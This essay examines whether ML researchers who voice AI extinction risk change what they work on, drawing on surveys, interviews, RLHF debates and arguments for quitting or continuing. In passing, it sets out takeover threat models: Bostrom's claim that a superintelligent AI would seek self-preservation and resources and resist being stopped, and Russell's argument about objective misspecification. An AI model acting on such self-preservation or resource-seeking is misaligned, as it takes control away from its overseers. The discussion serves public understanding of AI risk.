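# Do machine-learning researchers who worry about AI risk change what they work on?

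## Three claims, and what counts as acting on a concern

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence whose systems, including today's chatbots and image generators, learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. An ML researcher is someone who develops or studies such systems and either publishes on them or works on them in a company's research team. AI-risk concern is the stated view that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some ML researchers hold this view, as do many people outside the field.

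The debate over AI risk has always been partly about the people who voice the concern. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post, accused the frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Many people who had never followed the subject then asked why anyone would keep building a technology they thought might kill everyone.

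### The claims

Critics were asking versions of that question long before. In 2015 Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, recalled that around 2007 the usual reply to any warning was to come back when someone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed it. Then Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were worried, and the reply became that no real expert in the field agreed. Three claims have come out of these exchanges:

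- **The outsider claim:** the people who warn about advanced AI are not ML researchers.
- **The minority claim:** few active ML researchers agree with the warnings.
- **The conduct claim:** the ML researchers who do agree go on with the same research as before.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected the objections he had met as a computer scientist working on AI safety. His list includes "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders" and "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried". He answers the outsider claim by pointing out that nobody needs to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of engineered pandemics. He answers the minority claim by saying that scientific facts do not depend on a vote. That is true, but a reader who cannot check the technical arguments still has good reason to ask what the people who build the systems think. The conduct claim has no entry of its own,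 though Yampolskiy describes an "implicit" form of denial in people who accept the risk and then fail to act on it.

People often make the three claims together and treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them, but any one can be true while the other two are false. If only philosophers and essayists give public warnings, while most ML researchers privately agree and have already moved to safety work, only the outsider claim is true. If famous ML researchers give public warnings, hardly any of their colleagues agree, and the few who do have all dropped their old projects, only the minority claim is true. If famous researchers give public warnings and most of the field agrees, but everybody continues with the same projects, only the conduct claim is true.

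The three claims also need different evidence. A publication list shows whether someone is an ML researcher, and a survey can show how many researchers agree with the concern. The conduct claim is harder to test because it requires comparing the same person's work before and after they became concerned. A page on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* credits the arguments for AI risk with "lots of career changes". This doesn't show whether ML researchers changed what they work on, because a philosophy graduate who takes a job in AI safety has also changed careers.

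The outsider claim is often linked to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more intelligent than people could take control of the world in pursuit of almost any goal, because resources and self-preservation would help it achieve that goal. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises his position as the claim that any superintelligence derived from current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction. When Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, interviewed ML researchers for *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), those who knew of the concern associated it with Bostrom, Yudkowsky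 and MIRI.

### Capabilities research and safety research

The conduct claim is about research agendas, meaning the problems researchers choose to work on over several years, as seen in their papers, grants, students and jobs. Judging whether an agenda has turned toward safety requires a way to sort research.

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. The standard example is training a larger model on more data. Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. A recent example is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose method adds synthetic data to the material a model first learns from. This made the models better aligned and only marginally affected their general abilities.

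The two kinds of work also call for different proof. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make the system do. A mainstream researcher would count a model that passes 99.9% of a test as a success, but a safety researcher wants to know about the 0.1% it fails.

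Capabilities research is defined by its effect and safety research by its purpose, so a project can be both. One important example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that score well. A postdoc at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, lists RLHF under safety in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*. Richard Ngo points out in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that RLHF makes language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. He places it halfway between scaling, which means making models bigger, and work on resisting deliberate attacks.

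Even people who know RLHF well can only guess how much it sped up AI. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One commenter replied that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as roughly $10 billion of investment, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano thought that training on good sample dialogues would have worked about as well. After a long exchange, Christiano, who was judging his own work, estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter thought eight to sixteen weeks was closer.

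*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer evidence that the overlap is real. It gave 26 chat models a general capabilities score based on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks followed it. For two popular measures of whether a model gives answers that people prefer, the correlations were 79% and 62%. Capabilities tests correlate with one another at about 68% on average, so these "alignment" scores behaved much like one more capabilities test. A rising alignment score is therefore poor evidence that somebody has been working on safety, although the result concerns benchmarks of finished models and cannot show what any particular RLHF paper contributed.

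Purpose is no clearer as a test. A reader commenting on *Defining alignment research* observed that, by this test, training a frontier model in order to study its alignment counts as alignment research, and bet that part of Anthropic's scaling team sees its job that way. Whether this is self-deception depends on which of two hypotheses in *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* is true, and that remains unsettled: either safety researchers can do most of the important work with theory or with old, weak models, or they need the strongest models to learn anything useful. Capabilities work is hard to justify as a response to concern under the first hypothesis and easier under the second. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* raises the opposite problem, that advances in safety and alignment almost always speed up AI because companies immediately use them to ship products.

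Working on a safety-related topic does not prove that a researcher worries about AI risk, either. Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, told Kaufman in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) that getting better at specifying what we want from machines was a great research problem, and that he worked on it. He valued it for its present uses and thought nobody could yet do productive work on superintelligence risk.

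Much ML research belongs in neither category. Ngo calls it applications research, meaning work that improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far. Someone who builds models to read X-rays, becomes worried about superintelligence and carries on with X-rays has not changed agenda, but their work was never bringing superintelligence closer.

ETO, a group that tracks research trends, notes in *How we define AI safety tools* that there is no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research, so any count of researchers turning to safety depends partly on the definition chosen. Anyone making such a count should at least report the number both with and without RLHF.

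### Ways to act on a concern

Changing topic is the most obvious thing a worried researcher can do, but there are others, and they differ in how visible they are.

| What the researcher does | Does the research agenda change? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Switches topic | Yes | Papers, grants, students' theses |
| Adds a safety project | In part; the main line of work may continue | The extra papers |
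| Refuses a project or withholds results | Yes, if it redirects several years of work | Usually nothing |
| Changes employer | Only if the new job brings new problems | Job history |
| Leaves research | Yes, it ends | A gap in publications, with no reason attached |
| Speaks publicly | No | Interviews, signatures, posts |

Real cases tend to combine these. Coxon left a job and spoke out. Hubinger spoke out and stayed, and already leads an alignment team, so had no further switch toward safety to make. Someone looking only for changes of topic after a public statement would wrongly conclude that Hubinger had not acted. Geoffrey Irving, whom Tom Reed interviewed in 2026, has changed employers within one broad agenda, working as a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and as chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute.

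Refusals are the hardest actions to detect. Ngo reports that MIRI kept some of its theoretical research secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities. We know about that because MIRI is an organisation with a public policy. When an individual quietly declines a project, there is no paper, and often nobody else knows there was a decision. The RLHF discussion includes a disagreement that publication records could not settle. The commenter guessed that John Schulman, whose team Christiano credited with building ChatGPT, would have declined to work on RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing a bottleneck to commercial use. Christiano doubted it because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

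Speaking publicly takes an afternoon and leaves a permanent record, but a researcher may turn down two years of promising work without leaving any record. A tally made from public sources will therefore tend to make worried researchers look as if they talk more and do less than they really do. Nobody knows how large this error is, though it could be small if refusals are rare.

### Degrees of concern

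How a worried researcher should act, by their own standards, also depends on what they think should happen. Two people can agree that advanced AI might cause extinction but want very different responses.

The mildest claim is that a few people should study the problem. Alexander noticed in 2015 that the sceptics quoted in the press and their supposed opponents, the believers, both wanted "a couple of bright people" to start preliminary work, and that both opposed a ban on AI research. A computer vision researcher can hold this view and keep working on computer vision for life without inconsistency, as long as somebody else takes up the problem.

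A stronger position is that the field should give the risk priority. Its best-known expression is the one-sentence statement of 2023, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. For the field to give the risk priority, a fair number of people have to change what they work on. Signing the statement doesn't commit any one person to doing so, and a professor might reasonably respond by steering new students toward safety or pressing funders to pay for it. But it would be odd if nearly all the signatories changed nothing about their own work, their guidance to students or their funding requests.

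Some people think development should stop. Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, and Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Someone who agrees with either proposal but continues to train frontier models has to explain why, while the X-ray researcher does not, because neither proposal is aimed at that work. Irving, who told Reed that governments should slow the race now, thinks that agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, might be enough to do it. If so, the most useful thing a researcher can do may be to persuade those people, which would not change the researcher's agenda.

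These degrees do not correspond closely to how likely someone thinks disaster is. Kaufman heard estimates that ran from "overwhelmingly likely to go badly" to "overwhelmingly likely to go well", but found that many of the things people recommended did not depend strongly on the number, only on the risk being large enough to be worth reducing. Timing also matters. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out. This is a version of the argument from conduct, the inference from what researchers work on to what they really believe. Lazar and his co-authors included the condition because they suspected that most signatories thought the danger was still some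 way off. A signature, or a probability given in a survey, doesn't show which of these positions a researcher holds, so it is hard to know what change in their work to expect.

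## The claim that the alarm comes from outside the field

### The sceptics' case

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel of AI researchers to consider where their work might lead. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known critics of AI-risk warnings. One subgroup discussed the fear that people might lose control of AI, which the co-chairs traced to lay people, futurists and science fiction. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about such a loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which then do the same. The subgroup suggested explaining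 to the public why scientists felt comfortable. Despite this skepticism, it also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems will behave.

The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman cautioned that the comparison was limited, because the biologists had faced a sudden new ability to modify genes, while AI scientists openly described their own progress as somewhat disappointing. Some of the panel's comfort probably came from that slow pace, which didn't last. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and had seemed alarmist, but reported that a good fraction of AI researchers now felt differently. He attributed the change mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear after more than 50 years.

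In 2015 the debate focused much more on who was speaking. Ramez Naam, a technologist who had managed AI researchers but wasn't one, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had not, as far as he knew, worked substantially with AI. He then quoted four people who had: Etzioni, Ng, Michael Littman and Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of research. LeCun said that most people who ask whether a superintelligent AI might remove its own safeguards are not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". Scott Alexander replied with a list of prominent researchers who did take the risk seriously.

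Much of Naam's evidence doesn't address Bostrom's argument anyway. Littman dismissed computers "suddenly waking up", Ng doubted that the field was on a path to sentience, and Etzioni objected that intelligence doesn't bring free will. Naam added that nobody would want a self-driving car that might ask for a raise. Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to wake up. Two advocates of risk research had already tried to correct this misreading in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), explaining that they feared human extinction as a side effect of what a machine was doing.

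Ng had a better argument, about timing. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he had no idea how to work on it productively now. He saw no realistic path from the software he was shipping to anything dangerous. He noted that translation systems had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people, so people must learn in a very different way.

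Two years later, in Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks said that Musk and others who gave such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He said that he and his colleagues, by contrast, knew how hard it was to get anything to work in a product.

Littman objected to the AI-risk community's reasoning rather than to its members' job titles. In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, he worried that they were making deductions that were consistent with one another but that nobody was testing in the world. He argued that since we can't tell whether this is progress, it probably isn't. He thought human-level AI was many breakthroughs away, and his own work had made him less impressed with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. When he tried to replicate results, he often found that they depended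 on getting several settings in just the right range. In a follow-up email, he added that physicists can extrapolate to distant galaxies because they understand energy and gravity, but that intelligence is not that kind of physical quantity. He also said that nobody had substantiated the leap from more computing power to much more intelligence.

Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that the warnings came mostly from outside the field, and he attributed this largely to the field's history rather than to whether the warnings were right. Early AI researchers promised too much, lost funding and respect in an "AI winter", and learned to avoid anything that sounded like hype. Conitzer, an AI researcher himself, saw this caution at AAAI's 2016 conference, where Bostrom gave a talk. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom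 credibility he didn't deserve. Etzioni drew laughs by observing that the talk contained no data, though he granted that the subject made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president at the time, asked what experiments could test whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Conitzer assumed that most of the others shrugged and went back to their research. If he is right, the silence of AI researchers in those years is weak evidence of what they believed, because they would have kept quiet about the distant future whether or not it worried them.

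### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had AAAI send an anonymous survey in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, people with a long record of contributions to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. In the survey's only question, Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it.

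| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He drew this conclusion from the dates by describing 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

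Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the field's most prominent worriers as evidence that the field wasn't worried. Bostrom would have given the same answer, since he thought that AI researchers in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates, and perhaps many of his allies would have too. The two advocates in the World Economic Forum article expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to, and wanted research to begin early because they thought the research would take several decades.

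Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni had never asked researchers about a threat. Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers did ask, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity, possibly catastrophic. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore climate change.

Dafoe and Russell are right that Etzioni asked when researchers expected superintelligence, not how much it worried them. A Fellow who expects it in more than 25 years may be as worried as Russell or as relaxed as Ng. Only the 20 who answered "never" revealed much about their level of concern, and even they might fear a machine that falls short of Bostrom's definition. The survey doesn't show that experts are worried either. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts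 think superintelligence is inevitable, but that figure doesn't measure how many were worried. The replies do support Ng's view of the timing, since hardly any of the senior AI researchers who answered in 2016 expected superintelligence soon.

Etzioni responded that November but did not explain how a date could show a lack of concern. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and welcomed what he took to be a shared belief that scientists should judge AI risk from data.

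### What ML expertise can settle

According to the credentials argument, we can discount the warnings because the people giving them don't build AI. Whether this works depends on what the warnings assume. Conitzer and Russell set out the reasoning in the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's report on the future of AI research (2025). Machines may become more capable than people, and because it is hard to specify objectives correctly, they are likely to pursue objectives that conflict with ours. As Bostrom argued, such machines would probably try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and we would be unable to stop them. People who want more safety research usually add that useful work can begin now.

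Whether and when machines will overtake people is partly an ML question. Researchers know which methods fail outside a demonstration, and Brooks was appealing to that knowledge. But the field has a poor record of predicting when someone will remove today's obstacles. Conitzer notes that most AI and ML researchers had dismissed the line of work that led to deep learning before a few stubborn people made it succeed. Littman's doubt about raw computation now looks mistaken too, since large language models owe much of their ability to it. Dafoe and Russell cite a case from physics, in which Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that someone can find a path soon after an expert sees none, though it is a dramatic case and doesn't show that experts usually underestimate their own fields.

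Assessing the argument that objectives are hard to specify depends only partly on machine-learning expertise. Kaufman quotes Russell's mathematical version of the argument in *Superintelligence Risk Project*. Suppose a system optimises over *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective penalises doing so and an extreme value may bring a slightly better score. If a delivery system is scored only on speed, for example, nothing penalises it for making noise or endangering pedestrians. An economist can check this reasoning without having trained a neural network, but ML researchers are better placed to find out whether trained networks behave like Russell's optimiser.

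The premise about self-preservation and resources, known as instrumental convergence, belongs to decision theory and philosophy and needs the least ML knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of the term and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with concepts of this kind. This doesn't prove that learning the argument makes people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Some of the other 79% may also know the idea under another name. Still, an ML researcher who rejects the warnings may not have considered one of their main premises.

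Computer security specialists and people who study how companies and governments act in an emergency have some insight into whether people could stop a system that had started to misbehave. An ML researcher can estimate what the system would be able to do, but has no special insight into whether a board of directors would agree to switch off its most profitable product.

Ng's and Littman's objections are about the last question, whether anybody can do useful safety work now. ML expertise matters a lot for this question, because the answer depends on how closely future systems will resemble present ones. Yampolskiy replies to the "too far" objection that safety methods might take longer to develop than superintelligence. That's a good reason to start early if early work will carry over to later systems, which Ng and Littman doubted.

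A speaker's profession is fair evidence for a claim that rests on experience the listener can't check. If Littman says that deep learning results are fragile, his attempts to replicate them are a good reason to believe him over a philosopher who hasn't tried. If someone lays out an argument that the listener can follow, as Russell does with the *n* variables, their profession adds very little reason to believe it.

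Yampolskiy applies the credentials argument to AI researchers themselves. He writes that most of them are not safety researchers, and that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits. That is a fair warning about relying on the field's verdict, but relying on safety researchers instead would be worse. People seldom go into AI safety unless they already think the problem is serious, so a panel of safety researchers would nearly always conclude that it is. Some of them do see weaknesses in the case for alarm. Ben Garfinkel, who worked at Bostrom's institute, wanted AI safety to keep growing as a field. But according to the Future of Humanity Institute, he thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money was being spent because of them. Sceptical ML researchers could have supplied some of that scrutiny if more of them had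 addressed the arguments instead of the people making them.

### What Kaufman heard in 2017

Kaufman used interviews to try to find out what ML researchers were disagreeing about. A little over a week into the project, he described three camps in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017). Most ML researchers, he thought, considered human-level AI too distant for anyone to know what it would be like or make progress on its safety. Researchers who worked directly on general AI were more likely to think that it might arrive soon in a form similar to current systems, or at least that lessons from current systems would carry over, so they favoured making those systems safer. People around MIRI wanted a theory of intelligence and decision-making first. ML researchers mostly disliked this approach because they didn't think theory could advance without constant testing on real systems.

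Kaufman first wondered whether the ML community would take the risk seriously as advanced AI came closer. He dropped the question after concluding that members who thought advanced AI was close "generally do take it seriously and many work on it". If this were true in general, it would count against both the conduct claim and the outsider claim. It would suggest that ML researchers were unconcerned mostly because they expected advanced AI to be a long way off, and that those who expected it soon often worked on the risk.

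This evidence is thin, though. Kaufman gave no count. The 15 people he later thanked by name include several who were already known for work on AI safety, such as Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Victoria Krakovna, and who had an obvious reason to talk to someone investigating AI risk. He also didn't report whether the researchers who worked on the problem had switched to it from something else, which is what the conduct claim is about. One interviewee withdrew a finished write-up, so the published record of his conversations is incomplete.

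By September he had not decided whether AI risk deserved high priority. Highly qualified researchers held "massively different views" about how capable ML systems were and how capable they soon would be, and he thought that getting further would take much deeper ML knowledge than his own. His view, as an outsider who had spent most of a month on the question, supports the credentials argument. But it doesn't help the sceptics much, because the researchers who had that knowledge disagreed with each other.

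### The claim in 2026

The claim that the warnings come from outside the field is now plainly false. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in 2023 that he was "sounding the alarm", as MIT Sloan reported. Yoshua Bengio, another leading figure in deep learning, has also given warnings. Coxon and Hubinger came to public attention from inside a frontier company. In their chapter for AAAI, Conitzer and Russell write that researchers used to leave speculation about the future to philosophers such as Bostrom, but that a good number of leading academics have since signed public warnings. The two writers are hardly neutral on the subject, and their chapter does not reflect a vote of AAAI's members. But it appeared in a report whose panel included Horvitz, Selman and Etzioni, and it treats loss of control as a serious research topic, whereas the 2009 panel had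 recommended reassuring the public.

The claim is about half right as history. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did much to develop the modern argument, and neither is an ML researcher. But Dafoe and Russell note that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, all founders of computing or AI, had pointed to the risk long before.

Some critics now use credentials more carefully. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea that Coxon was an entry-level employee, because Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Marcus thought Coxon could testify to what people at those companies believe, but considered some of his other statements "out of his expertise". This is a better test than Brooks's because it applies to one statement at a time, and someone can learn a lot about language models by training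 them without learning much about whether humanity will still exist in five years.

Critics in 2015 objected that the people warning about AI didn't build it, but by 2026 others were objecting to warnings from people who did. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng also sees the warnings as a PR wave meant to shape regulation. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and thinks that AI leaders who talk about one must have "ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story on everyone else. Each complaint may be fair to some of the speakers, but accepting both as general rules would rule out nearly everyone who could give a warning.

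Motives don't settle the matter. Yampolskiy argued in 2021 that AI researchers have a financial interest in denying the risk, which is the reverse of what Ng and Huang allege. Huang also sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. The PR theory might explain why a chief executive talks about extinction, although Conitzer and Russell wonder whether companies gain from telling people that their product could end humanity. It is a poor explanation for Coxon, who resigned, or for Russell, who was already making the same argument while a professor at Berkeley, when Ng was still comparing the worry to overpopulation on Mars.

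## Why worried researchers carry on, and what critics make of it

Now that some of the best-known people in ML give warnings, critics can still doubt that they mean them. The argument from conduct goes like this:

1. If ML researchers believed that their field might kill everyone, they would stop working in it.
2. They have not stopped.
3. So they don't believe it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The second premise isn't true of everyone, since people such as Jacob Coxon have resigned, but many researchers who voice concern are still at work. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, a claim about what people do when they hold a frightening belief.

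Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that after Coxon's post spread, some readers thought the belief had to be fake, because anyone who held it would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. Others suggested a motive for faking it. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, calls the talk of doom a "scare tactic" that could persuade governments to adopt regulations that rich AI companies can meet and new competitors can't.

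Goedecke, a software engineer who finds the doomsday scenario too silly to believe, still thinks the people who describe it are sincere. They spent two decades explaining what they believed, and for much of that time the scenario was pure science fiction. David Krueger, an ML professor, made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The concern's long history shows that the companies didn't invent it to sell products, but it is much weaker evidence about what their current staff believe. Goedecke's post doesn't help with that question, because he uses "AI researcher" to mean roughly anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone.

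Critics can also reject the warnings without accusing anybody of lying. When the one-sentence extinction statement came out in 2023, a critic named Calo granted that many signatories held a "sincere, good faith belief" but asked how plausible it was, according to PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*. Ball thinks the technology companies spread a myth about their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, point out in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that even proof of lying wouldn't make AI safe. The argument from the researchers' conduct matters only to people who were relying on their word.

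### The case for stopping

With "ought to stop" in place of "would stop" in the first premise, the conclusion becomes that the researchers do believe their field might kill everyone, and are doing something badly wrong by carrying on.

*Do you work at an AI lab?* is an open appeal to company staff to quit. Some who replied wanted collective action instead, such as a union that would strike for a pause, though one worried that a union would put salaries ahead of human survival. US Vice President JD Vance, who does not support the regulation that many worried researchers want, made a related demand in September 2026. He wanted whoever was building "Frankenstein" to press the stop button themselves if it became dangerous, Andersen (2026) reports in *Bygger ni Frankenstein*. He also criticised developers for asking for global rules while they went on building, according to Times of Oman's *Don't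 build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026).

Lazar and colleagues argued that researchers and company heads who thought the danger was imminent should stop trying to make existing systems safe and call for their elimination. Even researchers who switched entirely to safety work would not meet this demand.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the moral case in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, also on their book's website, by comparing AI with bridges. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%. The low end of that range is ten thousand times the engineers' limit. Governments would immediately close a bridge that dangerous, even though its collapse would endanger far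 fewer people.

The comparison is hard to rebut as a judgement on the industry, but it works less well as advice to one engineer. A bridge usually stays unbuilt if its engineers refuse to build it, but a frontier model will probably be trained even if one researcher refuses to help. Vance's demand has the same weakness, because he asks each company to stop alone, which many of the people he was addressing think would achieve nothing.

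Defenders of company staff add that most staff don't expect their work to hurt anyone, so they aren't knowingly doing wrong. But ignorance is a poor excuse for staff whose chief executive has published an estimate of how likely such harm is.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many people in the field are neither lying nor fully convinced. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can all differ. Their example is Sam Altman's remark, before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there will be great companies". They think nobody who was picturing their friends dead would put it like that. On this reading, someone can give a probability of 10% when asked but never use it to decide anything.

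That is plausible, but researchers' calm is weak evidence for it. Oncologists also stay calm when they read most scans, though they take cancer seriously. A researcher who felt horrified by every new model would burn out and leave, so those who remain will be mostly calm whatever they believe.

### The reasons researchers give

*Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (Daniel Eth, 2023) lists seven reasons why worried researchers continue their work. Eth wrote it for a lay audience a few days after the extinction statement, because the apparent contradiction between researchers' worries and their work was pushing people towards "borderline conspiratorial thinking". He did not mean to defend or criticise the researchers. The list isn't based on a survey, so it doesn't show how common each reason is.

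Any of the seven reasons could be an excuse. One way to check is to ask whether the reason rules out any choices, as it should if it really guides what someone does.

**Their own work is harmless.** A commenter on Eth's post imagined the term "energy researcher" covering chemists who study reactions, engineers who develop solar panels and engineers who look for better ways to extract oil. Nobody would call the solar engineers hypocrites for warning about oil. The commenter guessed that most AI researchers are in the solar engineers' position, since someone who invents a programming language for statistics may publish at the same conference as someone who connects a giant language model to real-world machinery. If that's right, the first premise of the argument from conduct is false for most of the field, because "their field" includes work that has no bearing on the danger.

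A researcher who relies on this reason should have published little that makes general-purpose systems stronger, and should drop or redirect a project once frontier companies start using it for that purpose. People who train frontier models can't rely on this reason.

**Some worried researchers think AGI is inevitable and will go better if they are involved.** AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Elon Musk said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he preferred being a participant to being a spectator. According to Goedecke, many worried researchers think that the first AI able to improve itself will quickly outrun all the others and be able to stop anyone else from building one. On that view, a researcher who thinks they can build an AI that shares human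 values has to try to build it first. Paul Christiano expects a slower takeoff, but Goedecke notes that he had just joined OpenAI, citing a risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities defended that choice in an online discussion. The employee thinks the work lowers the overall risk of extinction or a comparable disaster, but sees around a 25% chance that it is a "horrible mistake". The employee also thinks the same work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world.

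Whether the bet is a good one depends on the sizes of the benefit and the harm as well as the 25% figure. Let *B* be the benefit to the world if the employee is right and *H* the harm if the employee is wrong. The bet has a positive expected value only if 0.75 × *B* is greater than 0.25 × *H*, which means the harm must be less than three times the benefit. The employee thinks the mistake would be "immensely harmful", so the answer depends heavily on the size of the benefit, which is hard to estimate.

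This reason is also hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else would do the job. If a replacement would do exactly the same work, the worried researcher isn't making AGI go better by doing it. To do that, they would have to do something the replacement wouldn't, such as refusing a reckless project, arguing for a delay or moving to the safety team.

Someone who carries on for this reason should therefore be selective about employers. They should turn down the same job at a less careful company, and be able to say in advance what their own company would have to do to make them leave. The Anthropic employee partly meets this standard by disapproving of the work elsewhere, although someone who already works at Anthropic gives up nothing by holding that opinion.

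It also predicts support for a deal that would slow everyone down. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers who say China will build superintelligence if they don't should at least raise the idea of a treaty. By September 2026 some industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, and LaBossiere notes that some had argued for legislation and treaties. He thinks this supports his theory about regulatory walls, so we can't tell from the calls alone who is right. Support for a rule that would make the speaker's own company lose its lead would be better evidence. Krueger thinks many company heads have given up on a deal too early, since governments could restrict the huge stocks of computer chips that the race depends on.

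**AGI is still far away.** This is the easiest of the seven reasons to check, because it applies only while a researcher expects AGI to be distant. Someone who relied on it in 2015, when they thought AGI was forty years off, should be doing different work if they now think it is five years off. If their work hasn't changed, distance was never the real reason. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's fear of extinction within a decade can't use this reason now.

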